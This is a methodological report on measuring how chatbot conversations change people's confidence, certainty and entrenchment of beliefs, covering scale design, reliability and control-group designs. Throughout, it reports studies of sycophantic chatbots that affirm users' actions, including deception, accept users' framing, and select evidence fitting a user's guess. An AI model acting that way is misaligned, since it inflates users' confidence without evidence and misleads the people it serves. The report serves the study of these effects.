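# Measuring confidence inflation and belief entrenchment after chatbot conversations

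## What can change in a belief during a conversation

Confidence inflation is a rise in a person's confidence beyond what their gain in accuracy, or the evidence they received, can justify. Belief entrenchment is a reduced tendency to revise a belief in response to good contrary evidence. Psychologists studied overconfidence and stubborn attitudes for decades before chatbots existed. Both subjects now apply to chatbot conversations, in which people bring their opinions, plans and half-remembered facts to programs that answer in fluent prose and often agree with them. ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to a figure cited in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), an experiment on how such conversations affect people's choices.

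Suppose a person thinks a factual claim is 60% likely to be true, discusses it with a chatbot, and then thinks it is 85% likely. She may have learned a relevant fact, or the chatbot may have just repeated her own guess in better prose. We can't tell which from the two estimates, or whether she would now dismiss a good counterargument. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need to ask more than one question and study more than one group of people.

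### Why agreement can raise confidence

Much of the worry concerns sycophantic chatbots, which agree with, validate or flatter the user more than the facts support. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared eleven leading models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often, even when the user described deception or illegal conduct. The agreement can be hard to spot. Participants rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots as objective equally often. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, a news account of the same research, describes a user who had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" and suggested that it came from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

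Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean different behaviours. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points out that some have tested whether a model agrees with false claims, and others whether it takes the user's side in a quarrel, backs the user's politics, or leaves a loaded question unchallenged. One form of sycophancy can increase while another stays the same. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed one model to be either mildly or strongly sycophantic. Both versions validated users in about 94% of test replies, but the strong version accepted the user's framing in 72% of them and the mild version in 59%.

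A chatbot's agreement is evidence for a claim only if the chatbot is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the amount by which agreement should raise someone's confidence. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so 60% is odds of 1.5 and 85% is odds of about 5.7. A reply justifies a rise from 60% to 85% only if the chatbot was about 3.8 times as likely to give it if the claim were true as if it were false. If the chatbot would have agreed either way, that ratio is 1, and its agreement alone should have left the person at 60%.

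A chatbot can mislead in this way without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes a user who sees some initial data, forms a hypothesis h\*, and tells the chatbot about it. An unbiased source would draw its next example d from the real process, with probability p(d | true process). A sycophantic one draws from p(d | h\*), the distribution one would expect if the user were right. A user who mistakes the second distribution for the first will update correctly at every step given that assumption, and her belief will concentrate on h\*. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over many such users, the probability of ending up with any given hypothesis stays exactly what it was before the chat. Each user becomes more confident, but users as a group get no closer to the truth. This result does not depend on vanity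 or wishful thinking.

An experiment tested this on 557 people using a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and guessed the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guesses "goes up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 can't tell which rule is correct, because the example fits both. Over three rounds, participants rated how likely their current guess was to be correct, from 0 to 100.

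- When the chatbot picked examples to fit the guess, confidence rose by 9.5 points and 8.4% of participants found the rule.
- With an unmodified GPT-5.1, confidence rose by 5.4 points and 5.9% found it.
- With even-number sequences that ignored the guess, 29.5% found the rule and confidence *fell* by 56.8 points.

The participants who learned most therefore ended up least confident. The puzzle is artificial, and participants rated their confidence in whatever guess they held that round, so part of the fall reflects people whose favourite idea had just been proved wrong. Still, the result is a very clear demonstration that confidence and accuracy can move in opposite directions.

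Political opinions also seem to respond to which facts a chatbot presents. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 participants. Brief chats with sycophantic chatbots made views more extreme and more certain, and chats with disagreeable ones did the reverse. The researchers attributed these effects to a one-sided presentation of facts, and people's enjoyment of the chats to validation. Certainty may also rise without new facts. *Unpacking attitude certainty*, a paper from before chatbots, separates certainty into two feelings, knowing what one's attitude is and thinking that it is correct. Repeating an opinion strengthened the first, and hearing that others agreed strengthened the second. Restating a view for six turns to an agreeable chatbot would plausibly strengthen both.

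### Five quantities

A belief's *position* is what the person holds. On a question with no agreed correct answer, the position is an attitude for or against. On a factual question, it is a judgment that a claim is true or false.

*Extremity* is how far an answer lies from the midpoint of its scale. DeMarree, Petty and colleagues (2020) use a scale from −3 (very bad) to +3 (very good) in *Documenting Individual Differences in the Propensity to Hold Attitudes With Certainty*. Two people who answer −2 and +2 on this scale hold opposite positions that are equally extreme.

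How sure a person is can also change, and this report separates two senses of that. *Confidence* here means the probability a person gives that a claim, or an answer of their own, is correct. *Certainty* means how sure a person says they are of an attitude or choice, whether or not anyone could check it. Researchers use the words loosely. Naveed and Fain, for example, asked people how "confident" they were in their opinions on a four-day working week, which we would call certainty. The difference matters even for a single answer. As DeMarree and colleagues note, a person can predict a score of 90% on a test and be only moderately certain of that prediction.

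*Accuracy* is how close answers come to the truth. It applies only to known-answer items, which are questions whose correct answer the researcher can establish independently of the chatbot. It does not apply to opinions, such as views on the four-day week.

*Entrenchment* is a reduced tendency to revise a belief. Unlike the other four, it is a disposition, so it can be observed only when the person encounters contrary evidence.

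A belief's extremity, the certainty with which someone holds it, and its resistance to change can vary separately, so they can't be treated as a single "strength of belief". A labour lawyer who knows the research on shorter working weeks may place herself at the exact midpoint of the scale, be entirely certain of that position, and be very hard to shift. Her neighbour may strongly agree that governments should ban single-use plastics, then move to neutral within a minute when someone mentions that sterile syringes are single-use plastics. DeMarree and colleagues point out that near-neutral attitudes can be stable and influential, while extreme ones can give way easily.

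Certainty is a better guide to entrenchment than extremity, because attitudes that people hold with certainty tend to resist change, but it is an imperfect one. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) reports three experiments comparing one-sided attitudes with ambivalent ones, and argues that certainty does not always strengthen an attitude. In *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, Luttrell, Petty and Briñol also describe mixed support for certainty as a predictor of which opinions last. Rathje and colleagues write that a preference for agreeable chatbots "may entrench beliefs". The rises in extremity and certainty make this a reasonable worry, but a separate test would have to confirm it.

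A person can also become surer for good reason. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people a series of decisions from a set of thirty, which ranged from sharing money with a stranger to forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either with no chat, after a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or after a chat with one instructed to be more sycophantic. Even the ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it drew people with opposite leanings closer together. They grew surer that they had chosen well, and on tasks with a correct answer they also chose more accurately. A reply can flatter the user and still contain useful content. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82.3% wrongly expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

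### From 60% to 85%

Suppose the person who moved from 60% to 85% was judging the claim that Lake Baikal in Siberia holds more water than North America's five Great Lakes combined, which is true. Her accuracy improved, because her answer was 40 points short of the truth before the chat and 15 points short afterwards. She may well have learned something, but she may also have been lucky, since a chatbot that endorses every claim will endorse true ones too. A single true item isn't enough to tell which happened.

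Suppose the claim was instead that Lake Superior holds more water than Lake Baikal, which is false. The same two ratings now put her 60 points from the truth before the chat and 85 points from it after, which looks like confidence inflation. The chatbot could have caused this without lying. Superior covers more than twice Baikal's area, and a reply that discussed area but left out depth would have contained only facts. If she could not have known that the selection was slanted, her reasoning may have been sound even though she became more confident in a false claim. To judge inflation, a researcher therefore has to consider the evidence she received as well as the correct answer. The researcher also needs many items to check calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct.

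The ratings don't measure entrenchment in either version. If she saw a table of lake volumes, she might switch to the right answer immediately, or she might dispute the table. A high confidence rating doesn't prove that someone will resist evidence. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) recruited Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and whose average confidence in it was about 81 on a scale from 0 to 100. After a chatbot argued against the theory with evidence, 23.1% of those who had started above the midpoint ended below it.

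### Finding out what the conversation did

The experiment by Costello and colleagues also shows the basic design for attributing a change to a conversation. Participants described their theory, a language model condensed it into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in that statement (the *pretest*). They rated the same statement again right after the chat (the *posttest*).

Answers can change between pretest and posttest for reasons other than the chat. People answer a repeated question slightly differently, and spelling out a belief may be enough to make them reconsider it. The researchers therefore used *random assignment*, giving each person a conversation by chance so that the groups differed at the start only by luck. Some participants had a *control conversation*, a chat of similar length on an unrelated topic (firefighters, the American medical system, or the merits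 of cats and dogs). Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 14.6 points among people who discussed it and by 1.4 points in the control group. The difference, roughly 13 points, is the effect of discussing the theory.

A change in belief is hard to interpret without a comparison group that doesn't discuss the topic. Naveed and Fain randomly assigned 200 people to four versions of a chatbot, all of which discussed the policy question. Certainty rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between versions. The rise could have come from chatting about the topic with any version, from putting one's reasons into words, or from answering the same question twice.

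A 13-point shift on one scale and a 0.38-point shift on another are hard to compare, so researchers often convert effects into *standard deviations*. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around their average, and is the square root of the average squared distance from that average. In the experiment with the control conversations, pretest ratings had a standard deviation of about 15 points, and Costello and colleagues report the effect as 0.88 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann also used this unit to combine thirty tasks with thirty different scales. Their ordinary chatbot brought opposite-leaning choices closer by 0.22 standard deviations. On tasks with correct answers, it raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations and people's confidence in their choices by 0.14. These last two figures can't show whether the added confidence matched the added accuracy,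 because each is relative to the spread of its own measure.

The size of a standardized change also depends on which standard deviation is used. In another experiment in *Just the Facts*, which also admitted only people at or above the midpoint, the standard deviation was 15.6 points before the chat and 24.6 after. Belief fell by an average of 10.9 points. The researchers divided this by the average of the two standard deviations and got 0.54, but dividing by the pretest standard deviation alone gives 0.70. Reports should therefore give the change in points on the original scale alongside any standardized figure.

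All of these are averages over groups. No experiment can show what the rating of the person at 85% would have been if she had spent the same ten minutes on cats and dogs, because she had only one of the two conversations. Within that limit, each question about a user has its own measurement.

| Question about the user | Measurement that answers it |
|---|---|
| Which side is she on? | Attitude rating on a for-or-against scale, at pretest and posttest |
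| Has her view become more extreme? | Change in the distance between her rating and the scale's midpoint |
| Is she surer of an opinion or choice? | A separate certainty question, at pretest and posttest |
| Does she think a factual claim more likely? | Confidence rating from 0% to 100%, at pretest and posttest |
| Is she closer to the truth? | Answers to known-answer items, scored against the correct answers |
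| Has her confidence outrun what she learned? | Change in confidence set against change in accuracy on the same items, and against the evidence she received |
| Has she become harder to move? | Her revision after good contrary evidence, compared with that of people who had a control conversation |
| Did conversations like hers cause the change? | Random assignment, and the difference in average change between the chat and control groups |

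## Writing the attitude, certainty and confidence questions

Suppose a resident talks to a chatbot about a proposal to close her town's centre to private cars at weekends. A basic set of questions for her might look like this.

| What it measures | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | "The town should close its centre to private cars at weekends." | −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree), with 0 as "neither agree nor disagree" |
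| Certainty that she knows her own view | "How certain are you that you know what you think about the closure?" | 1 (not at all certain) to 9 (very certain) |
| Certainty that her view is right | "How certain are you that your view of the closure is the right one?" | 1 (not at all certain) to 9 (very certain) |
| Confidence in a claim | "How likely is it that the centre's shops would sell less in the first year of closures than in the year before?" | 0% (certainly not) to 100% (certainly), with 50% as "equally likely either way" |

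Researchers should publish their exact questions, because the names of their measures can mislead readers. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), an experiment in which a chatbot argued against people's theories, seems to use "belief" and "belief certainty" for the same rating. It also reports the fall in that rating as both 10 points and 11.81%. Both figures can be right, since a drop from 85 to 75 is 10 points and about 12% of the starting value, but they are easy to confuse on a percentage scale, so points are the safer unit.

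### Attitude scales

An attitude scale should run from opposition through neutrality to support. If the lowest answer is "no support", a strong opponent and someone with no preference will both choose it, and the opponent can become much less opposed without changing her answer.

A five-point scale is often too coarse for measuring change, because a respondent who goes from mild to moderate support may tick "agree" both times. A shift like this is more likely to show up on a seven- or nine-point scale, although someone who starts at the top still can't go higher (a ceiling effect). With many more than nine points, it becomes hard to label each one with words that people can tell apart.

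The midpoint should mean only a neutral view. People who have never thought about the closure need a separate "don't know" option, off the scale. Without one, many of them will choose 0, and if they later form an opinion and choose +2, they will look like people whose neutral view became more extreme. The researcher should report how many people in each group moved from "don't know" to an opinion, and how many moved from an opinion to "don't know".

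Disagreeing with a statement should also mean only one thing. Someone who thinks the closure would be slightly good and someone who thinks it would be a disaster can both disagree that it would be "very good for the town". Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Scales that run between two opposite words avoid both problems. Blankenship, Machacek and Standefer (2023), in *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion*, measured students' attitudes to drug testing for welfare recipients by averaging their answers on five nine-point scales, including bad to good, harmful to beneficial and foolish to wise.

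### Ratings from 0 to 100

For a factual claim, researchers can ask for a probability directly. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited people who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. Before and after a chat, participants were asked to "indicate your level of confidence that this statement is true" on a 101-point scale from 0% to 100%. Their confidence fell by an average of 7.06 points when a chatbot they knew to be an AI argued against the theory, and rose by 0.82 points in the control group.

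The wording ties the rating to a particular statement, whereas "How confident do you feel?" would let people answer about their general mood. But "0% confidence" could still mean either that the statement is certainly false or that the person has no confidence in any opinion about it. Labeling the ends of the scale removes this ambiguity. Batista and Griffiths labeled 0 "Certainly Incorrect" and 100 "Certainly Correct", and a label at 50 would help too.

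Another solution is to put "unsure" at zero. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students used chatbots to find errors in machine-learning programs, and rated twelve statements about each program on a slider from −100 (confident that the statement is false) through 0 (unsure) to 100 (confident that it is true). When the researchers took the strength of each answer into account, students' beliefs were significantly less accurate after using the more sycophantic chatbot. When they counted only which side of zero each answer fell on, they found no significant difference, so a true-or-false quiz would have missed the effect, at least in a sample this small.

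If a slider's handle starts in the middle of a 0–100 scale, a skipped question looks the same in the data as a deliberate answer of 50. The handle should therefore appear only after the respondent clicks on the scale. The format should also be identical before and after the chat.

Some researchers instead ask people to choose an answer and then rate the chance that it is correct. With two options, the scale starts at 50% because a pure guess is right half the time. Defays (2025), in *From a Measure of Confidence*, analysed a test in which 41 master's students judged 60 statements about animal cries and capital cities as true or false and rated their confidence from 50% to 100% in steps of ten.

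### Round numbers and the meaning of 50

On a 101-point scale, most people pick multiples of ten, with some 25s and 75s, so the data pile up at a few values, a pattern called heaping. If a resident rounds to the nearest ten, a change from 74% to 76% shows up as a change from 70% to 80%, while a larger change from 76% to 84% doesn't show up at all. These errors partly cancel over a large group, but they make small changes in any one person hard to interpret. People still favor a few answers when the scale has fewer options. In Defays's data, a third of the first ratings were 100%, and one student used two of the six levels for more than 90% of the answers.

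The cluster of answers at 50 needs special care because people use that number to mean both "equally likely" and "no idea". Two residents might both answer 50 before the chat and 80 after it, even though one had read two good studies of shop sales that reached opposite conclusions and the other had never considered the matter. The chatbot would have outweighed real evidence for the first resident and supplied the only evidence the second had.

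When someone answers 50% because they have no idea, the number may not be a probability. The second resident may say 50% when asked how likely sales are to fall by at least a tenth, and 50% again when asked about a fall of at least half. Taken literally, her answers would mean that sales have no chance of falling by at least a tenth but less than half, which she surely doesn't intend.

Cut-offs at 50 add to the problem of an unclear midpoint. Ballot and colleagues admitted anyone who rated their theory at 50 or above, and counted those who later fell below 50 as new sceptics. By this count, the chatbot turned 12% of participants into sceptics, compared with fewer than 1% in the control group. But someone who chose 50 to mean "no idea" could have been counted as a believer at first and as a sceptic after moving one point. The average change in points doesn't have this problem.

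A "no idea" button beside the scale helps, but some people who could give a usable estimate will press it to save effort. Researchers lose fewer usable estimates if they instead ask anyone who answers 50 whether they meant that both outcomes are equally likely or that they don't know. Payment rules that reward honest probabilities can also discourage careless answers, but only where someone can check the outcome.

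### Keeping the claim the same

A change in confidence has a clear meaning only if both ratings concern the same claim. If a participant changes their answer between ratings, the question "How likely is it that your current answer is right?" measures confidence in two different claims.

Suppose a driver hears a rattle and is 70% confident that a loose heat shield is causing it. After talking to a chatbot, she is 80% confident that the cause is a worn wheel bearing. Her confidence in her "current answer" has gone up by 10 points. Now suppose the researcher also asks her again how confident she is that the heat shield is the cause.

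| Claim | Before the chat | After the chat |
|---|---|---|
| "My current answer is right" | 70% | 80% |
| The heat shield is causing the rattle | 70% | 10% |
| The wheel bearing is causing the rattle | Not asked | 80% |

The 10-point rise doesn't show two larger changes in her beliefs. Her belief in the heat shield has fallen by 60 points. If the rattle has a single cause and her first rating was coherent, she can't have given the bearing more than 30% at first, so her belief in it must have risen by at least 50 points.

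The researcher can fix this by having the participant rate both the original claim and the new one after the chat. If the researcher can list the likely causes in advance, the participant should also rate all of them before the chat. Asking her afterwards what she used to think about bearings is a poor substitute, because the chat may have altered her memory.

Two-option questions have the same problem. If a student first answers "false" with 70% confidence and later "true" with 60%, his probability that the statement is true has doubled from 30% to 60%, but his confidence rating has dropped by 10 points. Such switches are common even without a chatbot: when the students in Defays's data retook the test two hours later, they changed 20% of their answers on average. Defays therefore compared confidence ratings only where the answer had stayed the same. That works for studying the ratings themselves,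 but in a chatbot experiment it would exclude the people whose minds the chat had changed.

The number puzzle that Batista and Griffiths used has the same limitation, because participants rated whichever rule they held in that round. The averages show how people's confidence in their latest answer changed, but not how their confidence in any particular rule changed.

A fixed list of statements, like the twelve that Bo and colleagues used, works if everyone discusses the same subject. When participants bring their own beliefs, the researcher has to settle on the claim before the chat begins. Ballot and colleagues, like Costello and colleagues before them, had a language model summarize each participant's belief in one sentence. They also asked participants whether the summary was accurate, and excluded those who said it wasn't.

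People can interpret the same statement differently before and after a chat. Someone rating "electric cars are cleaner than petrol cars" may think of exhaust fumes the first time and battery factories the second. A more specific claim reduces this risk, such as "an electric car sold this year will cause less carbon dioxide over its lifetime, including manufacture, than a petrol car of the same size".

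### Two kinds of certainty

*Unpacking attitude certainty* (Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker, 2007) separates two feelings behind certainty: clarity (knowing what one's attitude is) and correctness (thinking that it is right). The first experiment used factor analysis, a method for finding which answers rise and fall together, and supported measuring the two separately. In the fourth, clarity and correctness each contributed independently to resistance to a persuasive message. A chat that raised only clarity could therefore still make a view harder to change.

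Blankenship and colleagues used four clarity questions and three correctness questions adapted from that research, answered on a scale from 1 ("not certain at all") to 9 ("very certain"). One clarity question asked students how certain they were that "you know what your true attitude on this topic really is". One correctness question asked how certain they were that their attitude was "the correct attitude to have".

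A chatbot could raise people's clarity about their attitude without raising their sense that it is correct, or the reverse. Suppose the resident has mixed feelings about the closure. The chatbot asks her a few questions, then sums up her view as accepting the closure if disabled drivers are exempt. She now knows what she thinks, but has no new reason to believe she is right. Her brother has always known that he opposes the plan. If the chatbot tells him that most traffic engineers do too, he may become surer that he is right, but he was already clear about his view. *Values and attitude certainty* (2022) reviews earlier research in which being listened to raised speakers' clarity but not their sense of correctness, and many chatbots respond attentively to what users say.

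*Values and attitude certainty* also reports an experiment on flattery by a computer, with 190 students. The students read an editorial against civil rights policies and wrote down their thoughts. The computer then gave some of them made-up feedback that their thoughts were strongly based on their important values. These students averaged 6.36 on attitude clarity, compared with 5.59 among students who got no feedback, but the two groups' attitudes did not differ significantly.

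Correctness averaged 5.57 with the flattering feedback and 4.92 with none. This gap was nearly as large as the one for clarity, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The effect on clarity remained after adjusting for correctness. The experiment is good evidence that feedback can raise clarity, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't affect correctness.

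Certainty of either kind can also change when the attitude does not. Blankenship and colleagues gave 241 students who favoured drug testing the same arguments against it, but told some that the arguments were strong and others that they were weak. Among students who were then told that they had refuted the arguments very well, certainty averaged 7.0 for those told the arguments were strong and 6.1 for those told they were weak. The two groups' attitudes did not differ significantly. A chatbot that praises a user for refuting a "powerful" objection might have a similar effect, which an attitude scale alone would not detect.

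The researchers averaged all seven certainty questions into one score, so we can't tell whether clarity or correctness produced the gap. A one-point rise on each of the four clarity questions alone would raise the average by 0.57. Scoring clarity and correctness separately avoids this problem. Because these questions refer to "your attitude", they also fall under the fixed-claim rule. If someone switches from opposing the closure to supporting it, with a certainty of 6 both times, their score stays the same even though their position has reversed. Researchers should report changes in certainty separately for people who changed sides.

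### Why several questions beat one

People don't always answer the same question the same way, even when their belief hasn't changed. In Defays's data, students who kept their answer still changed their confidence rating 45% of the time. The average difference between the two ratings, ignoring direction, was 9.1 points, and their correlation was 0.66 (1 would mean that the first ratings predicted the second perfectly). Some students may also have remembered their first rating after only two hours and repeated it, which would make the ratings look more consistent than they are.

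The *reliability* of a question is the share of the variance in people's answers that comes from real differences between them. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.) If a question has a reliability of 0.60, 60% of the variance comes from real differences and the other 40% from random error.

Averaging several questions reduces the error. With three equally good questions, the real part stays at 0.60, but the independent errors partly cancel and their variance falls to a third, from 0.40 to about 0.13. The reliability of the average is then 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.13), or about 0.82. The general rule is the Spearman-Brown formula, in which *r* is the reliability of one question and *k* is the number of questions:

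reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Combining two questions that each have a reliability of 0.60 gives a score with a reliability of 0.75. Three questions give 0.82 and five give 0.88. The gains shrink quickly, and a long questionnaire tires people, so three or four questions are often a sensible compromise.

For example, the three correctness questions that Blankenship and colleagues used had a combined reliability of 0.83, estimated from how well the answers agreed with one another. If the three questions were equally reliable, the formula implies that each had a reliability of about 0.62 alone.

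Reliability matters even more for measuring change, because both the pretest and the posttest contain error. Suppose confidence ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and a reliability of 0.60. Among people whose beliefs did not change, the differences between the two ratings would have a standard deviation of about 18 points. Averaging three such questions at each test would reduce this to about 10 points. Single ratings can vary less than this. In the control group of Ballot and colleagues, changes had a standard deviation of only 5.77 points, though participants had rated the same sentence shortly before and could have remembered their number.

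The formula assumes that the questions measure the same thing and that their errors are independent. Asking "How certain are you?" and then "How sure are you?" violates the assumption of independent errors, because a person who misreads one question will probably misread the other. High agreement between questions also doesn't guarantee that they measure the same thing. The seven certainty questions had a combined reliability of 0.93, although they covered both clarity and correctness.

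Writing several questions about a factual claim is harder, because a different claim may have a different probability. One option is to ask about the claim and, later, its opposite. If the resident gives a 70% chance that shop sales would fall and a 40% chance that they would stay level or rise, her answers add up to 110%. Subtracting the second from 100 gives 60%, and averaging that with the first gives 65%. The average also cancels any tendency to give high numbers to whatever statement is shown.

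## Choosing comparison groups and handling the first measurement

After writing the questions, a researcher has to decide who answers them and when. For example, a council might want to know whether discussing its weekend closure plan with a chatbot makes residents more confident that shops in the town centre would sell less in the first year of closures. It could find out in several ways.

### Four designs

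The cheapest design measures one group before and after the chat. It is good for trying out questions and learning whether ratings change, but without a control group it can't show that the chat caused the change.

A *posttest-only* design randomly assigns residents to the chat or to a control group and asks them for a rating once, at the end. If the chat group averages 80% and the control group 70%, the gap estimates the chat's effect, and no earlier answer can have distorted it. However, the council can't see which residents changed, or check whether those who started out undecided reacted differently from those who were already sure.

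The main finding on people's conviction that they are right comes from comparing two groups after a chat. Cheng and colleagues asked 800 people to recall a real conflict from their lives and discuss it with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. People who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves 1.03 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than people who talked to the other. The paper describes this difference between the groups as an increase of roughly 25%, which does not measure how much people's conviction changed during the chat. The workflow in Cheng and colleagues' preprint has participants recall the conflict, chat for eight rounds, and then rate how right they were, and it lists no earlier rating. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* also places the ratings at the end.

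The 25% is the gap between the two groups, divided by the non-sycophantic group's average. Working backwards, that group averaged about 4.2 and the sycophantic group about 5.2. The sycophantic chatbot may have raised people's conviction, the other one may have lowered it, or both. The same doubt applies to the two experiments in which people read a reply to an imagined conflict, where the gaps were 62% and 43%. The non-sycophantic reply in those experiments sided with a crowd that had judged the user to be in the wrong, so it could easily have pulled ratings down. The experiments are strong evidence that the choice of chatbot affects how right people feel, but they don't show how far either chatbot moved anyone from where they began.

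A *pretest-posttest control* design, which Costello and colleagues used for conspiracy beliefs, adds a rating before the chat to a posttest-only design. It supports the same causal conclusion and also shows the direction of change in each group and which participants changed their ratings. Its weakness is that it measures the effect of a chat on people who have just answered a question about the topic, which ordinary users have not done.

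The *Solomon four-group design*, named after the psychologist Richard Solomon, checks whether this matters. It runs the pretest-posttest and posttest-only experiments side by side, randomly assigning both who discusses the topic and who gets a pretest.

### What to compare the chat with

"Control group" can mean people who had no chat, people who had an unrelated chat, or people who discussed the topic with an ordinary chatbot. For example, certainty about the closure, on a scale from 0 to 100, might rise by an average of 1 point with no chat, 2 points after a chat about cats and dogs, 7 points after a chat about the closure with an ordinary chatbot, and 10 points after one with a sycophantic chatbot. Researchers could then correctly report that the sycophantic chatbot raised certainty by 9, 8 or 3 points more than the control, depending on which control group they used.

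| Sycophantic chat compared with | Difference | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | 9 points | What does this conversation do to someone who would otherwise have had none? |
| An unrelated chat | 8 points | What does discussing the topic add to spending the same time with a chatbot? |
| The same topic with an ordinary chatbot | 3 points | What does the extra sycophancy add? |

Researchers could use this experiment to report either that sycophantic chatbots raise certainty by 9 points or that sycophancy raises it by 3 points.

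Comparing chatbot users with people who don't chat is useful for deciding whether people should consult a chatbot at all. The measured difference includes the effects of everything that comes with a conversation, such as the effort of typing and the pleasant mood a friendly exchange may leave. The people who don't chat should wait as long between ratings as those who do, or the groups will differ in how well they remember their first answer.

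A comparison group that has an unrelated chat controls for the effects of typing, mood and waiting. But an unrelated chat doesn't make residents think about the closure, so a difference between the groups could still come from residents' own reflection rather than the chatbot's replies. Another group could write down their views on the closure and get no reply. If their certainty rose by 5 points, compared with 7 for the ordinary chatbot group, the chatbot's replies would account for only 2 of those 7 points.

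Comparing two chatbots that differ only in sycophancy, on the same topic, isolates the effect of sycophancy. But an ordinary chatbot may already favour the user's side, as Conlon and Schwardmann's did, so a small gap between it and a more sycophantic version could mean that both had a large effect. Adding a group that doesn't discuss the topic would show whether they did.

Researchers could also use fewer participants by having each person talk to both chatbots in random order and give a rating after each conversation. But the first chat may still affect the second rating, a problem called *carryover*. Liu and Zhang (2026) show in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* that averaging the difference between the chatbots over the two rounds gives the true effect plus half the carryover gap, which is the average carryover from the ordinary chatbot minus that from the sycophantic one. If the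 sycophantic chatbot raises ratings by 6 points more than the ordinary one, and 4 points carry over from it to the next round while none carry over from the ordinary one, the difference is 6 in the first round and 2 in the second, for an average of 4.

Researchers often test for carryover and combine the rounds if the test finds none. Liu and Zhang warn against this because, under mild conditions, the test has less power than a test of the effect using only the first round. They added an artificial carryover of 0.20 points to one sequence in a real experiment with a three-point scale, and the test failed to detect it. This biases the combined estimate by 0.10, when the effect in the original data was only 0.28. They still endorse the two-round design where researchers can give good reasons to expect equal carryover. That would be hard to argue for two chats about the same belief, since people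 can still be influenced in the second chat by a good argument they heard in the first.

### How a first answer affects the second

A resident who rates the claim at 70% before the chat may remember the number and enter it again afterward without reconsidering. She may also start from 70 and adjust too little, which psychologists call *anchoring*. Both make the measured change smaller than the real one.

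She may also want to look consistent. If she first answered 70% and now privately thinks 85%, she might report 72% because a larger jump would suggest that her first answer was careless. The same wish could lead her to defend her stated view more firmly during the chat. A sycophantic chatbot would then be agreeing with a firmer view, so the pretest could increase the chatbot's effect.

The first question may also make her think about the topic before the chat. She had no settled opinion about shop sales until someone asked, and by the time the chat begins she has remembered a bakery that closed after the last roadworks. The chatbot then has less to add, or she is better prepared to argue with it.

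Finally, she may guess the purpose of the study. Being asked the same question before and after a chatbot conversation strongly suggests that the researcher is looking for a change, and she may change her answer to be helpful or refuse to change it out of stubbornness. Researchers call these *demand effects*.

A control group removes a distortion only if the distortion affects both groups equally. If answering the first question makes everyone 3 points more confident, the 3 points cancel. Demand effects often won't cancel, because a resident in the control group who has just discussed cats for ten minutes has no reason to think anyone expects her view of shop sales to change. Comparing two chatbots that both discuss the closure is safer because both groups receive similar hints. Asking people at the end what they thought the study was about also helps, although some will work it out only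 when asked.

### A worked Solomon example

Suppose the council runs all four groups and gets these average confidence ratings after the chat.

| | Discussed the closure | Control conversation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretest | 74 | 70 | 4 |
| No pretest | 80 | 70 | 10 |

The chat raised confidence by 4 points among residents who took the pretest and by 10 among those who did not, so the pretest reduced the measured effect by 6 points. The 10-point figure is the better estimate for predicting what happens to ordinary users. Both control groups averaged 70, so the pretest did not change ratings by itself. It changed how people responded to the chat, or how willing they were to report that response.

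If the pretested groups had instead averaged 83 and 73, the pretest would have raised both averages by 3 points and left the effect at 10. A pretest that shifts both groups equally doesn't bias the estimate of the effect, but it would mislead anyone who quoted the averages as a description of public opinion.

These figures ignore sampling error, and the 6-point difference combines the errors of all four group averages. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, an experiment needs about 63 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point effect at the usual 5% significance level. For the same chance of detecting the 6-point difference between effects, it needs about 349 people in each of the four groups, or nearly 1,400 in total. Adjusting for the pretest in the groups that took it would reduce this total somewhat. A small Solomon experiment that finds "no significant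 effect of the pretest" is therefore weak evidence that the pretest has no effect.

### What a pretest buys

Researchers accept these risks because a pretest makes an experiment much more precise. Residents differ widely in their confidence before they talk to a chatbot, and in a posttest-only design those differences make the chatbot's effect harder to detect. A pretest lets the researcher predict each person's final rating from their first one and study only the variation that the first rating doesn't predict.

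For two equal groups, the usual approximation for the number of people per group is

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − *r*²) / *d*²

Here *d* is the effect in standard deviations, and *r* is the correlation between pretest and posttest within each group. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% *power*, the chance of detecting the effect if it exists. Without a pretest, *r* is set to 0, and detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 393 people per group. If *r* is 0.8, then 1 − *r*² is 0.36, and about 142 people per group are enough.

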